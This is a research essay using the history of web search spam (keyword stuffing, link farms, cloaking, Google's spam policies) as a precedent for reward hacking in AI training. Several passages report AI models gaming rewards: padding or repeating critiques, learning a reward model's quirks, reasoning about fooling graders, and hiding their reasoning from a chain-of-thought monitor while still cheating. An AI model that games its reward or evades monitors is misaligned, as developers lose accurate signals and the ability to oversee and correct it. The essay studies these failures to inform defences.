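# Web search spam as a precedent for the contest between reward hacking and reward-model defences

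## Search spam, reward hacking and the comparison between them

Web spam, or spamdexing, means pages or links that people make to win a higher search rank than the page's real value justifies. Reward hacking happens when an AI model in training scores highly on its reward signal without achieving what its developers meant the signal to measure. Search engines have written rules against spam for thirty years, and spammers have found ways round each rule. Similarly, AI developers now patch a flaw in the reward, and the model finds another. The search contest has a much longer record, so it may offer hints about how the newer one will go. How reliable those hints are depends first on how the two kinds of score work.

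### How a page earns its rank

A search engine cannot measure how useful a page will be to the person searching, so it estimates usefulness from other properties of the page, called ranking signals. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2004) divides these into relevance, which is the textual match between the query and the page, and importance, which is the page's general popularity regardless of the query. Engines often infer importance from links. The engine combines relevance and importance into one score and sorts the results by it.

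Relevance scores build on tf-idf, the frequency of a term on the page multiplied by its rarity across the whole collection. In the taxonomy's example, the word "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, a frequency of 0.2, and appears in 4 of 40 documents, a rarity of 10, so the score is 2. If the page's owner pastes in thirty more copies of the word, the frequency rises to 36 in 60 and the score triples to 6, but the page is no more useful to readers. (Working systems usually take the logarithm of the rarity, which changes the numbers but not the incentive.) The owner has no real control over how many other pages contain "apple", so the practical way to raise the score is to repeat the word.

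For importance the best-known measure is PageRank, Google's original link score, which treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. The total score of a group of pages breaks down as

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{static}} + r_{\text{in}} - r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{sink}}$$

where the terms are the score every page gets for existing, the score flowing in through outside links, the score leaking out through links to other sites, and the score lost at pages with no outgoing links. Somebody who owns the whole group can work on all four.

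Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as deliberate human action meant to produce an "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance" for a page, considering its true value. This strict definition covers anything people do to raise a page's rank without improving the page, including much of what search engine optimisers, the consultants who sell higher rankings, regard as ethical. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that most of these consultants would call a page spam only if it ranked for queries unrelated to its topic. Even that narrower definition covers seven of the top ten results for "kaiser pharmacy" on one major engine on 12 March 2004, which had nothing to do with the health provider's pharmacies.

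The keywords meta tag, for example, is a field in a page's header, invisible to ordinary readers, where the author lists what the page is about. Spammers filled it with terms people searched for. By 2004 search engines gave the field little weight or ignored it completely, so honest authors also lost any benefit from filling it in accurately.

### How a model earns its reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs. The policy receives a prompt $x$ and produces an output $y$. A verifier, which is any procedure that scores outputs during training, gives $y$ a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^{\star}(x,y)$ for what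 the developers want and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the score they can compute. Training uses only $\tilde r$, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the real objective.

Some verifiers are fixed programs, such as a suite of software tests or a checker that compares a final answer with the right one. They always give the same verdict on the same output, and it is often easy to state what they don't check. An answer checker, for instance, doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess with made-up reasoning gets the same reward as a proof.

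A reward model is a neural network that developers train to imitate judgements, usually by showing people (or another AI) two responses and recording which they prefer. The common Bradley–Terry formula puts the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training fits $r$ to the recorded choices. The network will then score any text, including text unlike anything the judges saw, and nobody can find its mistakes by reading its code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one such mistake. OpenAI had built a reward model to bring out a "Nerdy" persona, but it happened to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and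 the models trained on it learned to mention them. Developers may freeze a reward model for a whole training run, which makes it as unchanging as a test suite, or retrain it as the policy changes.

Training on human preferences usually includes a brake as well, the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

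The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The optimal policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose an exploit scores one point more than an ordinary answer, and the starting model would produce it once for every million ordinary answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, its relative odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so it appears once for every 45 ordinary answers. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{20}$, and exploits outnumber ordinary answers by nearly 500 to one. The penalty can therefore keep an exploit rare, but it applies just as strongly to a real improvement that is equally far from the starting behaviour.

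*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking by a policy that writes critiques of other models' answers. The developers first rewarded it for recall, the share of the points in a human critique that its own critique also made. It learned to produce far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. The developers switched to a measure that also counts precision, so that irrelevant points lowered the reward, and added a learned scorer. Late in a longer run, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and again its critique reward rose while its final judgements got worse. The developers then told the judge that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

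### Goodhart's law, with and without an opponent

Both examples fall under Goodhart's law. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern in 1997.

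The slogan form of Goodhart's law does not explain why the measure fails, and the reason matters here. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, using $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the metric.

The regressional kind arises from noise alone. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, choosing the items with the highest $M$ also favours those with high noise. When goal and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, an item that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, which is lower than its score but still well above average. This mild outcome depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, metric and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers, so stricter selection beyond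 that point lowers the expected true value.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the metric without affecting progress towards the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals, who knows that somebody is selecting on the metric $M$ and acts on that knowledge.

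Search spam is adversarial. The engine selects the results, and the spammer is an outside party who has a separate income and studies the engine. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) classifies keyword stuffing as adversarial. In training there is often no second party. The developer runs an optimiser, and the optimiser itself finds outputs that score well without meeting the goal. Wang and colleagues describe how high reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then drives the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. This is mostly the extremal mechanism. The lack of a second party also explains why spamming is defined as requiring deliberate human action, while reward hacking requires only a high score and a missed goal.

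The distinction is not absolute. Rogero reports that current models reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and a policy that does so looks much more like an opponent. Manheim and Garrabrant's category for this case is the cobra effect, in which a regulator gives an agent an incentive tied to the metric and that incentive creates the gaming. In French-colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A capable model trained on a reward is arguably closer to those rat catchers than to a spammer, since the developer supplied the motive. Some developers also build an opponent on purpose. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) pits a "Hacker" model, which produces high-reward outputs, against an "Auditor" that learns to detect undeserved rewards from the reward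 model's internal activations.

Outsiders can game a learned scorer too. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its approach with reward-hacking research on this point. It simulates outside authors who rewrite documents to rank higher under a language model that never changes. The paper ran 20 rounds in six subject areas and tracked how well a document's resemblance to the current winners predicted its quality, as scored by a separate model. The correlation started weak and fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. In three of the areas, the paper also tested rewriters that targeted randomly chosen features instead. The decline vanished in two of these and shrank by about two thirds in the other. Average quality barely moved in several areas and rose in one, so resemblance became a worse predictor of quality without the documents generally getting worse. The simulated authors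 did not plan ahead or model their rivals, which makes them much simpler than real spammers. Still, the result separates two easily confused questions, whether the measure is learned and whether an outsider is gaming it.

### Five predictions from the search record

Writers who compare search spam with AI have mostly gone no further than noting that Goodhart's law applies to both. In Pluralistic's *Goodhart's Law (of AI)*, Cory Doctorow describes how links were a good guide to a page's worth until Google made them valuable, after which people built link farms and spammed blog comments. His example of the same law in reward hacking is a robot vacuum cleaner that developers had rewarded for avoiding collisions. It drove backwards, because it had no collision sensor on its back. Writers on AI alignment have used Google's troubles as a warning since at least 2010. None of this is a forecast of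 what happens after the first patch or the tenth. The five predictions below are based on an interpretation of the search record and are worded so that evidence could contradict them. AI researchers have stated some of them separately.

1. Every fixed rule eventually falls to an exploit. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, asserts this of any proxy that developers use as a reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) was more guarded: a better reward model can in principle remove exploits that rest on a misspecified reward, and whether this works in practice was "arguably one of the biggest open questions". "Eventually" also needs a limit before anyone can check the claim. A search rule has to hold for as long as the engine uses it, whereas a reward has to hold only until training stops. A long, hard run on an unchanged reward, with score and real quality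 still rising together at the end, would count against the prediction.

2. Patches cause displacement, the move from a blocked exploit to another that still works. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the reasoning for AI. If $X$ is the best option under some criterion and a developer adds a penalty that excludes $X$, the next-best option may well be $X'$, the thing most like $X$ that escapes the penalty. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the neighbour may be just as dangerous, and goes on to discuss "semi-general" patches. The critique-writing model, which went from too many critiques to the same critique many times over, fits the pattern. A patch that lowers the total amount of cheating, with no other exploit growing to fill the gap, does not.

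3. Penalties cause concealment: the cheating continues in a form the detector does not recognise. Spammers who faced filters for repeated words scattered those words through copied news articles. On the AI side, Rogero describes how developers who build a monitor of the model's written reasoning into the training signal can end up with a model that obscures its reasoning and still cheats. Checking this takes a second detector that played no part in training. If the two keep agreeing as training goes on, the prediction fails.

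4. Patches also hurt honest work. Engines that stopped reading meta tags stopped reading the accurate ones, and a KL penalty strong enough to suppress an exploit can suppress a real improvement. Here the test is performance on tasks where nobody is cheating, before and after the patch.

5. The contest settles at a tolerated level of cheating instead of ending. Search had certainly not ended it by 2004, when Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina judged that engines still lacked a fully effective set of tools. There are two ways for this to be wrong, since cheating could fall to nothing or could grow until the signal is useless. It is also the prediction that leans hardest on there being an opponent. A spammer pays for domains and hosting and gives up when the traffic no longer covers the bill, so an engine can win a good deal just by raising costs. A policy has no bill to pay. The developer funds both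 the search for exploits and the defence against them, and if cheating in training does level off, it will probably be because the developer judged the next patch to cost more than the cheating it would remove.

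## How search engines and spammers answered each other, 1994 to 2026

Outsiders know about this contest mostly from the search companies' announcements, from researchers (some of whom worked for those companies) and from a trade press that writes for people who want their pages to rank. These sources record only spam that somebody noticed, so they omit any trick that fooled an engine for years without being caught. They can show that a rule failed, but usually not how many people beat it or for how long. Rules that worked also went unreported, so the record probably makes rules in general look weaker than they were.

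The engines also keep their ranking rules secret. In *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of about 250 publications, Castillo and Davison (2011) explain that an engine cannot disclose which page properties it weights heavily, because sites would optimise for them and make them useless. Spammers respond by trying to game any signal they believe the engine uses. When a new kind of spam follows a new rule, it is therefore based on spammers' guesses about the rule, and outsiders can seldom check those guesses.

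### Word counts and keyword stuffing

Full-text search of the web began in 1994 with WebCrawler, and the early engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them. The simplest keyword stuffing is the repetition that tripled the "apple" page's score. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe several variants in their taxonomy. Some spammers copied whole dictionaries into a page, which made it a weak match for almost any query. A weak match can still rank high for a rare query, because only a couple of other pages match. Others put popular search terms in long web addresses, since some engines counted those words too. Spammers could hide the extra text from visitors by setting it in the same colour as the background.

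Besides hiding repeated words in copied articles, spammers stitched pages together from other people's sentences. Researchers then looked for statistical traces of both. Ntoulas and colleagues, whose work Castillo and Davison describe, modelled how often each three-word sequence occurs across a large collection of pages. Spam pages tended to be either abnormally unlikely or abnormally likely under this model. Zhou and colleagues calculated the highest relevance score that a page with a given number of keywords could reach, and treated pages near that ceiling as suspect. Fetterly and colleagues compared five-word sequences across pages and found that pages with an unusually large share of borrowed phrases were more likely to be spam. However, even after the researchers had discarded near-duplicates, about a third of the web's pages had more shared phrases than original ones, so a strict cut-off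 would have wrongly flagged many ordinary pages.

Keyword stuffing has never quite gone away. Google's spam policies still ban white text on a white background, blocks of city names, and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural. The bans don't show that these tactics still work. Castillo and Davison think some of the crude spam comes from newcomers who try old tactics that engines know well and that do the rankings little harm. Supporting the first prediction, that every fixed rule eventually fails, therefore requires evidence that an exploit succeeds, not just that it is banned.

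### Links and link farms

The author of a page controls every word on it, so any score that depends only on the words is open to manipulation. According to Castillo and Davison, one of the original motives for PageRank was to add a signal that the author did not control. Google's founders published it in 1998. It gives page $i$ the score

$$p_i = c\sum_{j\to i}\frac{p_j}{\mathrm{out}(j)} + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

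The sum runs over the pages $j$ that link to $i$, each of which divides its score equally among its $\mathrm{out}(j)$ outgoing links. $N$ is the number of pages on the web and $c$ is the damping factor, usually 0.85. A page's score is the share of time a surfer would spend there if they followed a random link with probability $c$ and otherwise jumped to a page picked at random from the whole web.

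Spammers exploit the second term, the tiny score that every page gets just for existing, including a spammer's new pages. Someone who owns many pages can pool these scores, and a link farm is a set of pages used to do this.

Suppose a spammer owns a target page and $k$ boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Let $L$ be the score that reaches the target through links from outside the farm, after damping. If $b$ is the score of one boosting page and $p_0$ the score of the target, then

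$$b = \frac{c\,p_0}{k} + \frac{1-c}{N}, \qquad p_0 = L + c\,k\,b + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

Putting the first equation into the second and solving for $p_0$ gives

$$p_0 = \frac{L + (1-c)(ck+1)/N}{1-c^2}$$

With $c = 0.85$, $k = 100$ and no outside links, the target scores about 310 times as much as a page that nobody links to. The hundred incoming links multiply its score by 86. The links back to the boosting pages keep the score circulating inside the farm, which multiplies it by another 3.6. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved in *Link Spam Alliances* (2005) that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

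The farm's 101 pages together hold $101/N$ of the web's total score, which is exactly their share by number of pages, so the farm as a whole gains nothing. Its structure only moves nearly half of that score onto one page. Links from outside the farm do add score. If a spammer plants a link, perhaps in a comment, on a page with a thousand times the average score and fifty outgoing links including the planted one, that link helps the target as much as 133 more boosting pages would.

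Spammers can also cooperate. Suppose two spammers each own a hundred boosting pages. If they link their two targets to each other and remove the links back to the boosting pages, each target's score rises from 310 to about 573 times that of an unlinked page. The targets gain because they no longer pass score to the boosting pages, which don't need to rank. If the spammers share their boosting pages instead, each target gets the average of the two old scores, which helps only the spammer with the smaller farm.

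Good spammers may have stopped interconnecting their pages by the time the mathematics appeared. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that, in their experience, spammers already used all of these structures widely. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a trade writer objected that good link spammers no longer interconnected their pages and simply collected links from as many places as possible. The writer had so far read only the introduction, so the objection is weak evidence about the paper, but it is decent evidence of what the trade considered current. Both accounts could be right if only the skilled spammers had moved on.

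Engines could respond to link farms in several ways, one of which was to look for the farm's structure. Zhang and colleagues, cited in Castillo and Davison's survey, showed that links among a group's own pages can multiply the group's total score by at most $1/(1-c)$, or about 6.7. The farm above reaches that limit exactly. Because its score depends so heavily on $c$, an engine can compute PageRank with several values of $c$ and pick out the high-ranking pages whose scores climb steeply as $c$ rises. This makes the most effective farm conspicuous, and a spammer who disguises it by changing its structure loses some of the gain.

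Another answer was to treat all the pages on one domain as a single page. A spammer who wants a hundred boosting pages then needs a hundred domain names, at a few dollars each. By one estimate from 2005, a spammer earns only a few dollars per sale through a shopping site's affiliate programme and needs millions of page views to stay profitable, so the added expense matters. But search engines don't control the price of domains, and a rule that works by raising costs can fail when prices fall, even if no spammer finds a way round it. In the taxonomy, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that large farms were prohibitively expensive a few years before 2004 but had since become very common because registration and hosting were so much cheaper.

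Costs also matter less to people who aren't trying to make money. Engines treated the words of a link as a description of the page it led to, so bloggers could raise a page in the results for a phrase by agreeing to use that phrase in their links to it. During the 2004 presidential election, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page first on several engines. People had been publicly organising such "Google bombs" since 2001 and were still using them in politics in 2006, so the exploit lasted for at least five years after it became public. Google eventually revised its ranking to deal with them.

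### Trust, and the links that spammers bought or stole

If the free score is the problem, an engine can stop handing it out to everyone. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving it only to pages that a person has checked. TrustRank uses almost the same equation as PageRank:

$$t_i = c\sum_{j\to i}\frac{t_j}{\mathrm{out}(j)} + (1-c)\,d_i$$

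Here $d_i$ is zero for every page outside the vetted set, and the vetted pages divide a total of 1 among themselves. None of the pages in a link farm is in that set, so the terms in $(1-c)/N$ disappear from the farm's equations and leave

$$t_0 = \frac{L}{1-c^2}$$

where $L$ is now the trust that arrives through outside links. The number of boosting pages has dropped out. A farm with a million of them does no better than a farm with one, and if no trusted page leads to the farm, the target's score is zero. The factor of 3.6 from circulating the score survives, but it needs something to multiply, so $L$ is the only way in.

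The researchers tested this on the whole index of the AltaVista search engine from August 2003, grouping its pages into about 31 million sites. To choose the vetted set, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites from which one can reach many others. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, largely because some spammers had copied an entire web directory, links included. After dropping the sites that no major directory listed, the researchers examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178. They then sorted the 31 million sites by PageRank and cut the list into twenty groups, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. They also sorted the sites by TrustRank and cut that list into groups of the same sizes. Nearly 20% of the sites they sampled from the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups had virtually none.

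This is a strong result from only 178 seeds, but it has two caveats. The paper's first author judged which sites were spam, though experts at a search company had taught him how. More importantly, AltaVista had gathered the sites before the paper came out, so the experiment only shows how well TrustRank worked against spammers who weren't trying to beat it.

TrustRank also gives a score of zero to honest pages that nobody links to. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and all of them scored zero, though they had little to lose because PageRank had already put them at the bottom. TrustRank can also score bad pages too highly. In the researchers' seven-page example, a good page links to a bad one, which ends up with a score of 0.13, just above the 0.12 of a good page elsewhere.

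The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. That held when nobody gained by linking to spam, but spammers had an incentive to change it. Gyöngyi and colleagues already knew that spammers posted links on unmoderated message boards and built "honey pots", useful pages such as copies of technical manuals, which attracted honest links and passed the score on through hidden ones. Other spammers bought links. Google now bans links bought with money, goods or services to improve ranking, along with excessive link exchanges and links hidden in widgets that spread across many sites. Hackers who break into a site can also add hidden links to its pages without the owner knowing. All of these methods raise $L$, so the move from farms to bought and stolen links fits the second prediction, displacement, quite well. The evidence is weaker because nobody outside the search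 engine companies knows when, or whether, each engine began to rank by trust.

For links in comments, the search companies agreed on a "nofollow" tag, which a site can attach to a link so that it passes no ranking credit. Spammers kept posting comments. Castillo and Davison conclude that spammers' perception of the benefits has to change, since people who don't realise that a trick has stopped working will keep using it. By contrast, a policy's reward during training drops as soon as a patch takes effect, so training pushes the policy away from the blocked exploit. If another exploit is within reach, the policy should move to it faster than spammers moved to new tricks.

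### Cloaking

The filters described so far all assess the page that the engine receives. Engines collect pages with a crawler, a program that requests them one after another, and a server can often detect that a request comes from a crawler. Cloaking, the form that concealment takes in web search, means sending the crawler one page and ordinary visitors another. In Google's example, a site shows the search engine a page about travel destinations and shows users a page about discount drugs.

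A server can recognise a crawler by its network address or by the name it gives when requesting a page. Spammers reportedly keep and trade lists of the addresses that search engines use. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggested in 2004 that engines disguise their crawlers as ordinary browsers visiting from unfamiliar addresses, but Castillo and Davison point out that this goes against widely accepted rules of behaviour for crawlers.

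Even when its crawler poses as a browser, a search engine has to distinguish cloaking from normal change, since many honest pages differ from one visit to the next. In Wu and Davison's method, the engine fetches each page once as a browser and once as a crawler. If the copies are the same, the page passes. If they differ enough, the engine fetches the page once more each way, and flags it only if the two browser copies match each other, the two crawler copies match each other, and the browser copies differ from the crawler copies. This takes up to four requests per page, which is too many for the whole web, so in practice an engine would have to check a sample of suspicious pages or compare copies from its routine visits. Najork suggested a browser toolbar that sends the engine a fingerprint of each page as the user saw it.

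Spammers also found ways to do the switching in the visitor's browser. The server sent everyone the same page, but a script on it immediately redirected human visitors to another page. Most crawlers did not run scripts, because doing so for every page took too much computing. When engines started to scan the scripts for redirects, spammers scrambled the code, and the scrambling then became a strong sign of spam. Concealment can leave traces, so the third prediction does not imply that detection is impossible.

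Some of these tricks did stop working. One was the "302 attack", in which a spam page redirected the crawler to a reputable page. Until about 2005, engines treated the two addresses as copies of the same page and chose one arbitrarily to show in the results. If they chose the spammer's, people looking for the reputable page got the spam. Engines could fix this by correcting one procedure, without giving up a useful signal. Spam that exploits links and words is harder to stop, because spammers manipulate the same features that make those signals informative.

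Rules against cloaking also have to allow honest uses of it. Some sites used to send crawlers a version without menus and advertisements, which search engines welcomed because it was easier to index. Google now makes an exception for paywalls, as long as its crawler can see the same full text as a paying reader.

### Panda and Penguin

By 2011 many complaints about search results concerned pages that used none of these tricks. Content farms commissioned or generated articles to match popular searches. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) named eHow as an example. The articles contained the right words because they were written around them, but most were not very good.

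Google responded with Panda, a change to its ranking algorithm. On 24 February, in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), it said the change would lower the rank of sites that added little value or copied from others, and that it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. In April Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and began using data on which sites people had blocked, in some cases where it had high confidence. These additions affected about 2% of US queries. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reports that by August the change had reached most other languages, where it noticeably affected 6–9% of queries.

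These percentages measure how many searches returned noticeably different results, not how much bad content Google removed or how much good content lost ranking as well. Google's statements that searchers were happier and that many great publishers had gained traffic are probably true, but they would not reflect publishers who lost traffic unfairly. The data on blocked sites was also open to manipulation. Castillo and Davison observe that whenever search engines learn from the behaviour of the crowd, spammers can pose as ordinary users.

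Penguin followed on 24 April 2012. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) starts by praising "white hat" optimisation, such as making a site faster or using the words that ordinary people search for. Penguin changed how Google enforced its existing quality guidelines, targeting sites that Google believed were breaking them. Google (2012) declined to disclose the signals it used.

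Search Engine Roundtable reported that Penguin affected about 3% of queries, and that Matt Cutts, then head of Google's webspam team, gave examples including keyword stuffing, link spam and "spun" articles (copies with some of the words swapped). Eighteen years after WebCrawler, and after more than a decade of link-based ranking, keyword stuffing was still common enough for Google to build an algorithm partly against it. This partly supports the fifth prediction, that the contest settles at a tolerated level of cheating, because the cheating did not end. However, Google's announcements contain no measurements that would show whether it had settled at a particular level.

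### Mass-produced pages and borrowed reputations

On 5 March 2024, Google introduced three more rules against practices that it said were growing in popularity: scaled content abuse, expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse (Google, *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024).

Google's rule on scaled content replaced a ban on automatically generated pages meant to manipulate rankings. The old rule was hard to enforce because Google could no longer always tell whether low-quality text came from a machine alone. The new rule covers many pages produced by any method mainly to manipulate rankings, so site owners can no longer claim an exemption by hiring cheap writers to touch up machine text. But the rule now depends on the owner's purpose, which is harder to observe than the method, so enforcement relies more on judgement and honest site owners have to guess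 what is allowed. In its guidance on AI-written material, Google says generative AI can be useful for researching a topic and structuring original work, but warns that using it to produce many pages without adding value may break the rule.

The other two rules concern reputation and continue the history of $L$. If an engine trusts established sites, a spammer can buy the domain of one whose owner has let the registration lapse. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site and affiliate marketing on a site that once belonged to a government agency. Gyöngyi and colleagues had restricted their vetted set to sites with an identifiable institution behind them because such sites were less likely to turn to spam, but an expired domain keeps its old links after the institution has gone.

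A spammer can also rent space on a site that is still in good standing, a practice known in the trade as "parasite SEO". This works because Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. The assumption is reasonable, since a new page has few links or visitors of its own to judge it by, but it also means that a page of payday-loan reviews ranks better on a university's site than it would on its own.

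The changes to this rule over the next two and a half years are the best-documented sequence of moves in this history, because Google published each version of the wording. In March 2024 the rule covered third-party pages with "little or no first-party oversight or involvement", and sites had until 5 May to comply. Hosts could avoid the rule by getting involved. By November Google had reviewed cases with white-label services, licensing deals and partial ownership. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), dated 19 November, closed the exception after about eight months, so that a page placed to exploit the host's ranking signals broke the rule regardless of the host's involvement.

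This looks like displacement, although Google did not say how many of those arrangements were new. Some publishers may have had licensing deals for years and been caught by a rule aimed at others. Google clearly expected more moves, because its Q&A for site owners covers relocating a penalised section. Moving it to another part of the same site may count as evasion and lead to wider penalties, and moving it to another established site may create the same violation there. Moving it to a new domain is usually fine if that domain has no established reputation to exploit.

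Publishers then complained to the European Commission. According to the report carried by Euronext, the Commission found that Google was demoting news sites and other publishers when they included content from commercial partners. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* cites Reuters for the view that Google changed course to settle an investigation that could have ended in a fine. On 30 August, two days after Google published its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties that its reviewers impose by hand under this policy stopped affecting results for users in the European Economic Area. Google says that an overbroad application of EU law could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its results. The publishers' complaint is an example of the fourth prediction, that patches hurt honest work, but both the publishers and Google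 have an interest in the outcome.

Google also changed its criteria, and this change applies worldwide. In November 2024 it had written that content remained third-party however much the host was involved. Its reviewers now ask whether the host has put in enough editorial oversight or other input for the section to count as part of the site. A publisher's coupon section, run with a specialist partner but curated, labelled and linked from the home page, will probably pass. An unsigned article selling CBD oil on a business magazine's site, copied from a marketplace and not linked from anywhere else on the site, probably won't. Google had considered the host's involvement in March 2024, stopped in November and resumed in 2026, and this latest change was not a response to spam.

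Google now has two remedies for the same exploit. Outside Europe it can demote the offending pages, but inside Europe it can only stop assuming that they are as good as the rest of the site, after which its systems gradually learn to rank that section on its own merits. Comparing how the same pages rank in, say, Paris and New York over the coming year would give some evidence of which remedy works better. That evidence would be useful to developers who have to choose between penalising a reward hack, as demotion does, and correcting the reward, as the European remedy does.

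### AI answers and the updates of 2026

Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results and offers a conversational AI Mode. People who used to want a high rank may now want a favourable mention in the generated answer. On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening definition in its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the change applied existing rules to AI responses and added no new ones.

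The old spam rules may not transfer easily to generated answers. Keyword stuffing and link farms target a ranking score, but a generated answer also depends on how a language model reads its source pages. In *CHASE*, simulated authors did something close to exploiting this when they rewrote documents to rank higher under a fixed language model. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, points to a Cornell Tech paper on why a rule covering generated answers is difficult to enforce at the source. Google's change of wording shows that it takes the problem seriously enough to name it, but doesn't show how often anyone succeeds.

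Google has meanwhile been announcing spam updates more often. Google logs them on its Search Status Dashboard:

| Spam update began | Rollout took | Days since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 March 2024 | 14 days, 21 hours | 153 |
| 20 June 2024 | 7 days, 1 hour | 107 |
| 19 December 2024 | 7 days, 2 hours | 182 |
| 26 August 2025 | 26 days, 15 hours | 250 |
| 24 March 2026 | 19 hours, 30 minutes | 210 |
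| 24 June 2026 | 2 days, 1 hour | 92 |
| 18 August 2026 | 2 days, 16 hours | 55 |
| 24 September 2026 | 13 days, 16 hours | 37 |

Four spam updates in a year is the most since the log began in late 2021, though 2024 had three. The shrinking gaps between updates are only weak evidence that the contest is speeding up, because there are few gaps and the run seems to have ended. Google had gone 47 days without another spam update when it logged its next general ranking update on 10 November. If the contest is speeding up, one possible reason is that AI lets spammers adapt faster.

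The log also leaves out what each update did. PPC Land (2026) noted that the August update came with no list of targets, no blog post and no new policy. Google may have closed a new exploit, tightened an old filter or extended a method that already worked in English, and the log entry would look the same. Site owners, including spammers, can see their traffic change but can't tell which rule was responsible.

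## Field measurements of spam and of enforcement

Researchers outside the search companies can check parts of this history by repeating the same searches for months, following the results, and counting how many lead to spam before and after somebody acts against it. Their counts bear mostly on the second prediction, displacement, and the fifth, a tolerated level of cheating, because they show what spammers did next and how much spam remained.

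### How outsiders count spam

Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), in *Juice*, followed a botnet, a network of hacked websites under one operator's control. Cloaking software on each site sent Google's crawler a page stuffed with popular search terms and links to other hacked sites, and sent people arriving from Google to a scam. Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the original page. After about forty attempts, the researchers found a site owner who gave them a copy of the software, which let them watch the network from the inside from October 2011 to June 2012. The botnet used 1,497 hacked sites in that time. The researchers then looked for those sites in search results they had been collecting every four hours since April 2011.

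Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, studied shops that sold counterfeit luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014 they ran 1,600 Google searches a day, 100 for each of 16 brands or product types, and checked the top 100 results of each search for cloaking. They found 2.8 million poisoned results, meaning results that spammers had pushed up the rankings to bring people to these shops. The results led through 27,000 "doorway" sites, many of them hacked, to 7,484 shops. The researchers traced 58% of the results to 52 campaigns by comparing the pages' code.

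The researchers also examined whether enforcement reduced the shops' sales. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the researchers placed test orders about a week apart and used the difference in order numbers to count the orders in between. This overstates sales, because a shop assigned the number before the customer paid, but it shows when business rose or fell.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" from Google (through the Startpage front end), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. Their main measure was the number of affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when readers buy something. Honest reviewers use these links too, so they are a much less reliable sign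 of spam than a counterfeit shop is. However, every page the researchers inspected with more than 100 affiliate links belonged to a spam site.

### How much spam enforcement removed

In the first two studies, most enforcement came late or reached very little of the spam:

| Enforcement | Time before it acted | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
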